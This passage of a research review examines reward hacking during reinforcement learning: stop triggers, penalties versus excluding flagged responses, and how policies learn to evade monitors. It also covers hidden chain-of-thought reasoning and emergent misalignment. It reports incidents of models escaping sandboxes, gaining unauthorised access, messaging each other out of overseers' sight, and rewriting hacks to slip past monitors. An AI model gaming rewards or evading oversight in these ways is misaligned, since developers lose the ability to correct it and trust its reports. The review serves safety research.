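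The initial hack rate did not determine the onset. Sampling more responses per prompt tended to make it earlier, presumably because the policy found the hack sooner. At a hack rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 responses has a 1.6% chance of containing a hack, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Putting easy problems first, which is common practice, also led to early hacking. Deng and colleagues suggest that honest successes are rare among the hard problems left for later, so hacks have less competition.

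They then used the simulator to choose four promising orders for the training prompts and tested those orders in real runs. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four baseline orders, and accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The baselines included an order that put the most hackable prompts first and another that put easy prompts first, so the gain over an ordinary random order may be smaller.

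A later onset gives the developer more useful training before a stop, but it doesn't close the loophole. The simulator needs earlier runs on the same prompts and a detector that recognises the hack, so it can't predict the onset of an exploit that nobody has noticed.

### What a late stop may leave behind

Reward hacking that is detected late could waste training and also make the model misbehave outside the training tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic report that learning to hack coding tasks made a model misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. They taught the model about several hacks through synthetic documents or hints in the prompt, then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's production runs. One hack made the program exit with a success code before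 the tests ran.

MacDiarmid and colleagues date the onset of hacking to when the policy hacks more than 2% of episodes, and found that broader misalignment, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors, rose with it. In the illustrative run, onset comes at about step 43 under their definition, more than 50 steps earlier than under Deng and colleagues' definition. A trigger set at 50% would allow much of the hacking that MacDiarmid and colleagues associate with broader harm.

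Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny found that misalignment rose as hacking began, but did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute and found consistent hacking but inconsistent misalignment. In one test, the model could fabricate a colleague's legal violation to expand its own role. One 7-billion-parameter model did so 65% of the time, though its average across the misalignment tests was 12.8%.

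In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on varied coding environments without first teaching them the hacks. Both models learned to hack often, but their scores on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six misalignment tests stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Whether hacking leads to broader misalignment therefore depends on the model or the training method, in ways nobody has yet identified. The evidence is a good reason to set a low threshold, but it doesn't establish that a hack rate below 2% is safe.

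Later safety training may repair only part of the damage. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model could remain misaligned in some contexts after further RLHF. Yudelson and Ivanov list three measures that worked for MacDiarmid's group: preventing the hacking, varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in that setting.

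Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, examined this pattern with supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then trained it on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Afterward, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard test questions. When the prompt asked for answers formatted as code, the rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%. A developer who used only the standard questions would have thought the repair was complete.

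Ordinary tests can also miss the damage after reinforcement learning. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments known to be hackable. In simulations, the model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, but it appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader or reward for misbehaviour. The checkpoint from before this training never made such attacks. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint is therefore safer than trying to train the behaviour away and relying on tests to confirm that it has gone.

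### Choosing the action

A trigger can lead to any of five actions, and each leaves something in place.

| Action | Immediate effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Someone investigates | Training continues, hacks included |
| End the episode | One attempt stops | The policy's tendency to hack |
| Drop the environment | Hacks there earn no more reward | Habits already learned, and similar flaws elsewhere |
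| Pause the run | All updates stop | The policy in its current state |
| Roll back | The policy returns to an earlier checkpoint | The environment that rewarded the hack |

The threshold should depend on the action it triggers. Five unnecessary alerts in 1,000 checks are a nuisance, but five unnecessary rollbacks could ruin the training schedule. A developer can set a low threshold for an alert and a higher one for a pause, as long as someone has time to read the alerts.

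Ending the episode is a good response to behaviour that could do harm within a single attempt. Anthropic's classifier for escapes from test environments blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A false alarm wastes one episode, so the trigger can be very sensitive. Ending episodes doesn't change the policy unless those episodes also earn less reward, as in the pole-balancing exercise.

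Dropping an environment works best when the developer measures the hack rate in each one separately. If 50 environments supply equal numbers of episodes, a policy that always hacks one of them and never hacks the others has an overall hack rate of just 2%. Removing that environment would end the reward for the hack and keep 98% of the training data.

However, the environment with the most suspicious responses may not be the most harmful. In one of Deng and colleagues' set-ups, the policy earned full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt. Many early responses that did so were incorrect programs, and far fewer clearly hard-coded the answers. Yet hard-coding eventually dominated training. The simulator's estimates of how hacking spreads between prompts can help a developer decide which ones to inspect first.

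### Rolling back and restarting

A pause prevents further damage, but the policy keeps what it has already learned. If the illustrative run halts at step 93, the policy will still hack close to 40% of episodes when training resumes. Resuming on repaired environments might reduce the hacking, which would no longer earn reward, but any broader effects could remain. A fall in the hack rate is also weak evidence of recovery, because it can be temporary. In one of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the policy learned to hack, lost the behaviour as its reward collapsed, and later learned it again more robustly.

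A rollback discards legitimate improvements along with the hack. The last checkpoint below the threshold is often a poor one to restore. In the illustrative run, the hack rate is 1.6% at step 40, so if training restarted there in the same environment, the rate would pass 2% again after about four steps. If training restarted from step 10, where the rate is 0.2%, that would take about 33 steps. The developer needs to save checkpoints often and keep old ones, since the best one to restore may come from well before the first alert.

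If a run is rolled back and resumed in the same environment, the reward still favours the hack. The hack may appear later on the second attempt, since onsets varied between Deng and colleagues' repeated runs of the same recipe. When Anthropic rolled back three days of a run in February 2026, it also changed the environments before resuming.

Superficial patches may not stop a model from exploiting its reward. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulations in which models look for loopholes in sets of rules while the researchers keep adding patches. It reports that exploitation continued unless a patch repaired the reward function itself, and that later outputs often kept the same exploit mechanism.

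Telling the policy not to hack works especially poorly as a repair. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added a prompt that forbade reward hacking in the strongest terms. The hack rate fell, then rose again. In Prime Intellect's experiments with "silver", an instruction not to write about metals made hacking take off at step 41 instead of step 64, possibly because it primed the model with related words. Banning the letter "v", which should have ruled out "silver", also encouraged the hack, because it made the visible task harder and the hidden bonus became the easier source of reward.

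The repair should also cover more than the exploit that caused the stop. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that, while preparing, screening and auditing its coding environments, Xiaomi found many exploit paths that it had not seen during training and that its existing clean-up procedures did not cover.

A developer can use the discarded policy to test the repair. If that policy still earns a high reward in the repaired environment but fails a stricter check, the loophole is still open. The developer should then keep the discarded run's responses out of later training data, because even a small share of cheating examples can prime a model to hack, as in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments.

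## How training gets past penalties and triggers

When a developer penalises responses that a monitor flags, training makes flagged responses less likely and unflagged ones more likely. If some unflagged responses contain the same hack, training can reduce the number of flags without removing the hack. A hard stop doesn't have this effect within a run, because setting it off doesn't change any response's reward. But if the developer keeps restarting until a run passes, a hard stop can still favour hidden faults over several runs.

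### What each restraint reinforces

Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a programming problem it can't solve. Every answer earns 0.5 for its format, and passing the tests adds 3. Twelve answers are honest attempts that fail. The other four are hacks that pass, and the monitor catches three of them. The table gives each answer's reward minus the group average.

| Restraint | Honest failure | Flagged hack | Missed hack |
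|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a stop that hasn't fired | −0.75 | +2.25 | +2.25 |
| Excluding flagged answers from the update | −0.23 | No update | +2.77 |
| Penalty of 3 | −0.19 | −0.19 | +2.81 |
| Penalty of 4 | 0 | −1.00 | +3.00 |

With no restraint, or with a stop that hasn't fired, training reinforces all four hacks equally, so it doesn't favor the one the monitor missed. Exclusion removes the reward for the flagged hacks but doesn't discourage the missed one. The penalty of 4 discourages the flagged hacks, which may make similar hacks rarer too. But it also creates the largest difference in reward between flagged and missed hacks, which gives the policy the strongest incentive to hack in ways the monitor misses.

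Which of these effects is stronger depends on the monitor's errors. If the errors are random, the missed hacks have nothing in common for the policy to learn. If the monitor consistently misses one kind of hack, the policy can shift towards that kind.

Ending an episode with no reward is also a penalty. In this example, a hack would lose the 3.5 points it would otherwise have earned, which gives the model an incentive to evade detection. A developer can avoid that incentive by leaving the ended episode out of the update. Anthropic aimed to avoid rewarding evasion when it built its classifier for escapes from test environments.

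### Selection through restarts

Suppose half of all runs of a recipe stay clean, 30% develop a hack that the trigger detects, and 20% develop a hidden hack that it doesn't detect. If a developer restarts with a new random seed whenever the trigger fires, the finished model will have a hidden hack 29% of the time (0.2/0.7). Without the trigger, it would have a hidden hack 20% of the time and a hack of either kind 50% of the time. If only 10% of runs stay clean and 70% develop the detectable hack, restarting produces a model with a hidden hack two thirds of the time.

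If a fraction s of runs passes the trigger, restarting can multiply the probability of any hidden fault by at most 1/s. In the second case, s is 0.3, so the limit is about 3.3. A penalty has no comparable limit because it acts on every update.

The limit holds only if the recipe stays the same. A developer who changes the environment after each stop, and keeps whatever change prevents the trigger from firing, is also optimising against the trigger. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a precaution against this. The company doesn't train directly against its monitors, but it uses their findings to decide what to repair. It therefore tests each repair on a separate, simple evaluation and takes the training data from a third source. Because the monitors aren't used to develop the repair, they can still check it independently.

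One of Anthropic's tests suggests that repeated feedback from a monitor helps a model evade it. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably detected, to make the hacks harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still detected every hack often enough to count it as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between them, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically adversarial, since it doesn't train against this monitor. A developer who did train against its monitor would give the policy many more than 50 attempts, though with only a score as feedback.

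### Penalising flagged responses or excluding them

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark that Josh Engels and Neel Nanda advised on, compares penalties with exclusion on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. The model had to solve LeetCode programming problems, but a loophole let it replace the function that tested its code. The rewards were 0.5 for format and 3 for passing the tests, and the penalty was also 3. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. With no intervention, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps and ended up hacking 79% of the time.

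The researchers tried four monitors, with three runs for each combination. The first used exact labels. The second used the same labels with some flipped at random to lower its accuracy to 90% or 70%. The third was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The fourth was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge.

| Monitor | Flagged responses penalised | Flagged responses excluded |
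|---|---|---|
| Exact labels | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Labels 90% accurate | 15% on average, with one run of three hacking | Less effective than the penalty |
| Labels 70% accurate | No run above 20% | Less effective than the penalty |
| Probe | 0%, with no run hacking | One run of three hacking |
| Judge | No run above 20% | Two runs of three hacking |

Across all the monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in one of the 15 runs with a penalty and four of the 15 with exclusion. The judge's overall accuracy during training was only about 50%, but it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks, so most of its errors were false alarms. Catching that many was enough for the penalty to work, but with this judge both methods left the model noticeably worse at programming than they did with the more accurate monitors.

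At the same monitor accuracy, exclusion preserved slightly more of the model's programming ability than a penalty did, with a final score 2.3 percentage points higher. This is probably because penalizing a wrongly flagged answer discourages whatever was good about it.

Excluding flagged responses can also fail. In one run, the monitor flagged more than half of the responses, which left a small batch in which a few missed hacks dominated the update. Even with exact labels, hacking rose slowly. The policy sometimes gave a correct answer while also trying to replace the tests. These answers didn't count as hacks, so training continued to reinforce them.

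In the runs where hacking took over, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first and last ten steps. The researchers thought this suggested evasion but had too few runs to be sure.

### Measuring evasion over more runs

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the programming experiment with ten runs per setting and twice as many steps. The penalties did much worse this time, and the model still learned to hack in most runs, whether the monitor was a probe or a judge. The earlier probe was trained on examples of the same loophole, while the new one was trained on other kinds of data, which may explain much of the difference.

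Random errors were far less harmful than systematic ones. Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made random errors suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. A developer who tests a monitor only on a fixed set of examples could therefore badly overestimate how well it will work as a penalty.

The policy first evaded a probe by using hacks that the probe had misclassified from the start. Once hacking was common, the policy's internal representations also shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score. Excluding flagged responses prevented this shift, but the policy could still exploit the probe's original errors. When a judge flagged the responses instead, excluding them worked no better than penalizing them.

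Wong and colleagues also measured the penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. Settings with a relatively larger penalty had less hacking (a correlation of −0.65) but shifted somewhat more away from the probe (a correlation of magnitude 0.24). In the strongest setting, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only wrong answers, which the probe scored as harmless.

A penalty can also make a trigger less reliable, even if the trigger uses a different monitor. In three runs with a penalty from one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that had never contributed to the reward fell by 30% to 34%. So if a developer uses one language model to penalise hacks and another to decide when to stop training, the policy may learn responses that both models accept.

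Better monitoring did help in two other tasks. In a medical chat task, the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Wong and colleagues used easier questions, a more sensitive threshold, and either a stronger judge or a probe with exclusion. The hacking rate fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, where the hack was to invent facts, a similar combination with a judge cut hacking by 86 points, but the version with a probe cut it by only 9. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

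*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to both penalties and exclusion. Its method, GRAFT, lets the model learn from flagged hacks but confines those updates to a small set of added parameters, which the developer deletes after training. The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), tests GRAFT with monitors that never flag hacks under certain conditions that the policy can learn to recognise. Deleting the parameters could remove undetected hacks as well as detected ones, presumably because the two kinds share much of what the model has to learn. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

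### When hacking pays despite a monitor

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing its task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns more on average even after the penalties, training favours treating the rule as an obstacle. Baum argues that more training can then make the agent less safe, because it gets better at avoiding detection.

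The rewards in the LeetCode benchmark make it possible to check when this happens. Let P be the penalty, d the probability that the monitor flags a hack, f the probability that it flags an honest attempt, and s the probability that an honest attempt succeeds. Then

average reward for a hack = 3.5 − dP

average reward for an honest attempt = 0.5 + 3s − fP

so honesty pays better when

(d − f) · P > 3 · (1 − s)

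With a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty of 3, a hack earns 0.8 on average. Wong and colleagues point out that an honest attempt earns more, 1.25, if it succeeds 35% of the time. But an honest attempt that never succeeds earns only 0.2. The two break even when honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, so this penalty deters hacking on easier problems but not on harder ones. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that, without any monitor, every run on their hardest set of problems learned to hack, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set.

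Raising the penalty to 4 makes honest attempts earn more than hacks at every level of difficulty, as long as the monitor keeps catching 90% of hacks. If the policy finds a kind of hack that the monitor catches only 20% of the time, that hack earns 2.7 on average, and honest attempts earn more only on problems the policy solves at least 87% of the time. Deterring that hack on impossible problems would take a penalty of more than 30. At that penalty, with a 10% false-alarm rate, an honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time would earn about −1.5, so the policy would earn more by writing something useless that the monitor never flags.

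Baum's conclusion therefore holds only if the monitor's errors follow a pattern and training samples responses that exploit it. The simulated monitors with random errors did not meet the first condition, and penalties based on them worked well. The real probes and judges met both conditions.

The size of the penalty also matters. *hacktrace* (2026) trained a model on programming problems with penalties from two detectors. With a penalty of 1 or less, a detected shortcut could still earn more than an honest failure. After 120 steps with a penalty of 1, shortcuts made up 30% to 39% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. With a penalty of 0.5, they made up 53% or 81%, depending on the detector. After longer training with a penalty of 1, the shortcut rate was 0% with one detector and 50.9% with the other.

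In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) are more optimistic than Baum about penalties, under certain conditions. Economists have long held that rare inspections can deter misconduct if the fine is large enough. A person can pay only so much, but a developer can set an AI agent's penalty at any size. Gans and Holden find that rare, random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance when an audit will happen. Stronger auditing also makes the remaining violations better hidden.

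If the agent can erase the evidence, the monitor flags hacks no more often than honest attempts, so d − f in the inequality above is zero and no penalty is large enough. Gans and Holden recommend reducing the gain from misconduct instead, for example by giving credit for stopping. If the developer gives 1 point to an agent that honestly reports failure, the right-hand side becomes 2 · (1 − s), and the original penalty of 3 with a 90% accurate monitor is enough at every level of difficulty. The credit reduces the penalty needed, but the monitor must still flag hacks more often than honest attempts.

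### KL penalties and hidden reasoning

Baum also argues that reward can favour motivated reasoning even when nothing evaluates the reasoning directly. The optimiser reinforces the whole response, so if a hack succeeds, training also reinforces whatever chain of thought led to it, including any argument that the hack was allowed. A monitor that reads the chain of thought may still notice the hack.

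Penalising what a chain-of-thought monitor finds can make the monitor less effective at detecting reward hacking. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes an experiment that added such a monitor to the reward. A little optimisation made the agents more capable and better behaved, but with too much, they hid their intentions in the chain of thought and continued reward hacking at a significant rate.

A KL penalty can have a similar effect even though it contains no monitor. In *Preliminary investigation* (June 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) followed up a pattern from their earlier experiments. They told models about three weaknesses in a programming environment and asked them not to use them. The problems were so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% honestly. They compared training without a KL penalty to training with one at β = 0.02, using three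 random seeds for Olmo-32b and one for Qwen-2.5-32b.

The models learned to hack with or without the penalty, but Olmo consistently mentioned the hacking less in its chain of thought when the penalty was on. The researchers call reasoning unfaithful if it doesn't match what the model then does, for example when the model reasons about solving the problem and then hacks. About 70% of Qwen's reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty, compared with nearly 100% with it.

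The penalty was too weak to prevent hacking. With β at 0.02, the penalty for adopting a hack with a starting probability of 1% is at most 0.09 points, whereas passing the tests earned 4 points before the algorithm rescaled the rewards. But the penalty applies to every token, including the reasoning. If the model can carry out the hack without reasoning about it, mentioning the hack earns no extra reward and moves the text away from the reference policy, so even a small penalty can make the model mention it less often.

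UK AISI tested this explanation by applying the KL penalty only to the output tokens, which cut unfaithful reasoning to about 50%. It also tried keeping the full KL penalty and subtracting 0.5 points when a language model judged the reasoning unfaithful. This made the reasoning almost entirely faithful, but UK AISI is unsure whether optimising for such a judge has side effects.

Models with faithful reasoning about their hacks were also about three times as misaligned in other tests. This was true of both the model trained without a KL penalty and the one trained with the KL penalty and the reward for faithfulness, so removing the KL penalty can't be the only cause. Perhaps a model that reasons about cheating learns a general willingness to cheat, while one that hacks without reasoning mostly memorises a trick. A KL penalty might therefore make hacking harder to notice but less likely to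 affect other behaviour. The evidence for this is thin. In the earlier experiments, Golechha and colleagues found almost the same average misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with β at 0 (4.0%) and at 0.02 (4.3%).

The same three hacks worked on every problem, which makes them unusually easy to use without reasoning. More capable models may be able to use a wider range of hacks this way. UK AISI found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always produce known exploits without a chain of thought in several test environments when researchers tried to elicit them. A developer who relies on a chain-of-thought trigger should therefore consider excluding reasoning tokens from any KL penalty.

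### Chains of thought that leaked into the reward

Developers can also train against a monitoring signal by accident. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected graphical computer use, office work and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases, preference models also received the chain of thought and could have rewarded reasoning that looked good. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

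Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but that the error could have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test, models had to complete a secret side task without being noticed. On transcripts with long chains of thought, the success rate was about 0% for earlier models and about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. It's unclear whether the error caused the increase, because Mythos Preview is also a much more capable model. Anthropic judged that there was a low overall risk that training had distorted its alignment evaluations.

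Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the error is part of a pattern. An earlier, separate error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's chain of thought had also been exposed to the reward, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this. Redwood worries less about current models than about later ones, whose safety cases may depend on signals that training was never supposed to affect. If developers use the affected models' reasoning to start training new models, those models could also inherit any habit of hiding their reasoning.

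The criticism is persuasive for the larger error, which would have been easy to catch. Redwood suggests reading 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of episodes contain the chain of thought, the chance that a sample of 100 includes none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. But for an error affecting 0.01% of episodes, the same check would find an example only about 1% of the time. Redwood also suggests changing the chain of thought in a recorded episode, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the reward changes. This test is better suited to rare errors because a developer can automate it.

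Redwood also gives reasons not to overstate the importance of the incidents. Anthropic's risk assessment relies little on the chain of thought, so protecting it was not a top priority. One of Redwood's researchers guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that accidental exposure isn't the main cause. The researcher thinks a likelier cause is that Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its output, so training on the output changes both. Redwood praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of the reward. But UK AISI points out that OpenAI applied some optimisation based on the chain of thought in deliberative alignment, a method for teaching models to reason about safety rules.

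### Could a model game a stop knowingly?

Everything so far could happen without the model understanding anything about its training. To game a hard stop on purpose, though, the model would have to care about what training does to it later and have some idea of what the trigger measures. A stop takes no reward away from the response that sets it off, so a model that aimed only to score well on its current task would have no reason to avoid it.

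Models have already acted on guesses about how someone would check their work. Gans and Holden discuss an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they expected a check on how they had obtained them, so they kept attacking other systems and looked for ways to defeat the check. OpenAI's grader performed no such check. The incident shows that models can try to evade oversight that has never penalised them in that task, though it isn't an example of gaming a training stop, because these agents were trying to get a good score.

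Researchers have also tried to measure whether training makes models seek reward for its own sake. Apollo Research, a safety lab, and OpenAI developed a test that uses synthetic documents to teach a model what its grader favors and what another authority, such as users or the law, favors. They then check whose preferences the model follows at different points in training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the effect they had found in Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards, but did not find it. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the model or its training recipe.

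## When developers have stopped, rolled back or continued a run

Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted reinforcement learning on advanced models in 2026 and later published their reasons. According to those accounts, people decided to act after seeing what a model had done or learning of an incident. Neither company attributes a stop to a KL limit, disagreement among reward models or a preset numerical training threshold. On several other occasions, work continued after staff had received a warning.

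### Anthropic's three-day rollback

Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model, tended to hack its rewards, and Anthropic didn't detect this until late in training. In its account, Anthropic gives no hack rate and mentions no rollback. It had begun building tools to monitor what its models learn during training, and over several model generations these grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment.

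In February 2026 Anthropic caught a problem sooner. Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from environments that did mention one. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, restored a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behaviour, and changed the environments.

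KL divergence would not have been a reliable signal here, because a harmless change of layout can raise it just as much. An ensemble of reward models might not have helped with the caveats either, since models trained to reward honesty could all have scored them highly. Anyone who reads the responses can easily see both habits.

Anthropic writes only that it "noticed" the notes. It doesn't say whether a person or an automated monitor saw them first, how common they were, or what rate would have been low enough to ignore. Of the four parts of a hard stop, the company disclosed the action and what it changed before restarting, described the signal only in general terms, and gave no threshold.

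### Findings that did not stop the run

Anthropic also found more serious behaviour while training the same model. Its *System Card* for Mythos Preview (2026) describes a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers also read summaries and transcripts at many points during training.

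In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get past network restrictions, and in about 0.01% it succeeded and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut. In about 0.2%, it responded to an obstacle by gaining more access to the computer it was working on, and telling it not to didn't always help. Anthropic calls the network behaviour "highly concerning", but its account of these findings mentions no pause or rollback.

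A trigger set at 2% of episodes, the rate MacDiarmid and colleagues use to date the onset of hacking, would not have fired for any of these behaviours. That threshold may suit a model that games its tests, but it is far too high for one that breaks out of its environment. Rare behaviour is also hard to catch at any single check. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.01% of episodes and a developer reviews 300,000 transcripts in 100 equal batches. The full set should contain about 30 instances, but each batch has only a 26% chance of containing at least one.

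The monitoring also has known gaps. Before publishing its April risk update, Anthropic tested a key component on realistic reward hacks, and the component detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. It didn't reliably detect some hacks in which the model completed only the graded part of the task, and it struggled with a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader accepted it. These are ordinary ways to exploit a verifier or a judge, so the missing 10% could matter a great deal. In a few training episodes, the model's internal activity also suggested that it was reasoning about its grader, though its chain of thought didn't mention this.

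Anthropic held back an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours of testing before letting staff use it as an agent. The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the company made the model available internally on 24 February. The most concerning behaviour emerged only in later use, which Anthropic was monitoring. The company admits that when it first deployed the model internally, it didn't know how much risk the model posed. Loosely similar reward hacking had appeared during training, but it wasn't clear how that would carry over to real work.

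Anthropic responded with something closer to a soft penalty. It added training environments that tempt the model to exceed its permissions or take destructive shortcuts, and penalised it for doing so. Because these environments give no reward for finishing the task, the model gains nothing by misbehaving more discreetly. This avoids part of the problem with penalising flagged hacks in ordinary tasks, where an undetected hack can still earn reward.

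### The April freeze and a restarted run

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could vet them. Staff had to decide what to do about each environment that the automated review flagged, and flaws were accumulating faster than they could fix them. The company had also found that misconfigured code had caused some runs to accidentally train on the chain of thought.

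In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the system that runs them. The environments' owners used the time to test and repair them, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

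That is a high figure for environments already in production, but it isn't a hack rate, because it counts environments rather than episodes and combines exploitable rewards with tasks that didn't work. Anthropic doesn't break the figure down or say that training stopped during the freeze.

The rebuilt review still depended on human reviewers, who dismissed some correct flags. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the environments' owners to reduce false alarms.

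Anthropic also restarted the training of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of a bug in a supervised dataset, according to passages from its August risk report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The dataset contained examples of bad behaviour followed by an honest admission. It was meant to teach the model only to make the admission, but because of the bug, the model also learned the bad behaviour. When researchers wrote the start of a harmful response for the model, it continued the response about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a comparable point.

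Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic still rolled training back to a point before the dataset, "out of an abundance of caution". This was supervised training, so reward hacking didn't cause the problem. The case is still useful because Anthropic compared the model with an earlier model at the same stage. A developer could turn that comparison into a numerical trigger, though the quoted passages don't mention one.

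### The summer pause at Anthropic

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 evaluation transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It later found a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, found nothing else as serious.

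Anthropic paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. During the pause, it built the classifier that blocks attempted escapes. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review and others pending an improved classifier. The company doesn't say how many environments it paused or how it decided which were higher-risk.

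A trigger during training might not have given any warning. Anthropic found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, for example by treating the real internet as a simulation. The same bias appeared in training transcripts, but it didn't become more common during training, so a rule based on a rising trend would not have been triggered. Tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe either.

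Anthropic then tried its newer monitors on the incidents, and the live classifiers reliably caught this kind of behaviour. However, a monitor that reads the chain of thought after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. The model's reasoning led that monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A second monitor that looks only at network traffic would not be misled in this way.

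### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to stop before its agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that began reinforcement learning in May or June. The company's technical report gives the dates:

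- On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on a shared software server, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to add their own.
- By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
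- On 4 July, heavy agent activity made the server unavailable. OpenAI took it offline the next day, blocked the known routes and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.
- On 19 July, another alert led to a wider investigation, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs.

About eight weeks passed between the internal team's first observation and the decision to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported the early warnings. The monitor worked on 27 June, and the staff who investigated understood much of what was happening. They had the authority to advise against a stop, and did. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or its significance.

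The July repair fixed the environment but did not roll back the policy. Rebuilding the server erased the message board, but the agents came from a model that had trained while the old board existed, and by 8 July they had found a new way to leave messages. Rolling back only the policy can also be insufficient. In a separate test described by Axios, another internal model found signing-key material left by earlier agents and used it to create an administrator credential. Restoring an old checkpoint would not have removed that material. A developer may therefore need to restore both the weights and any systems the policy could change.

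After the incident, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors to review millions of past episodes. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents had begun probing their surroundings for forbidden routes more often. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing tool, copied the original and received a positive reward.

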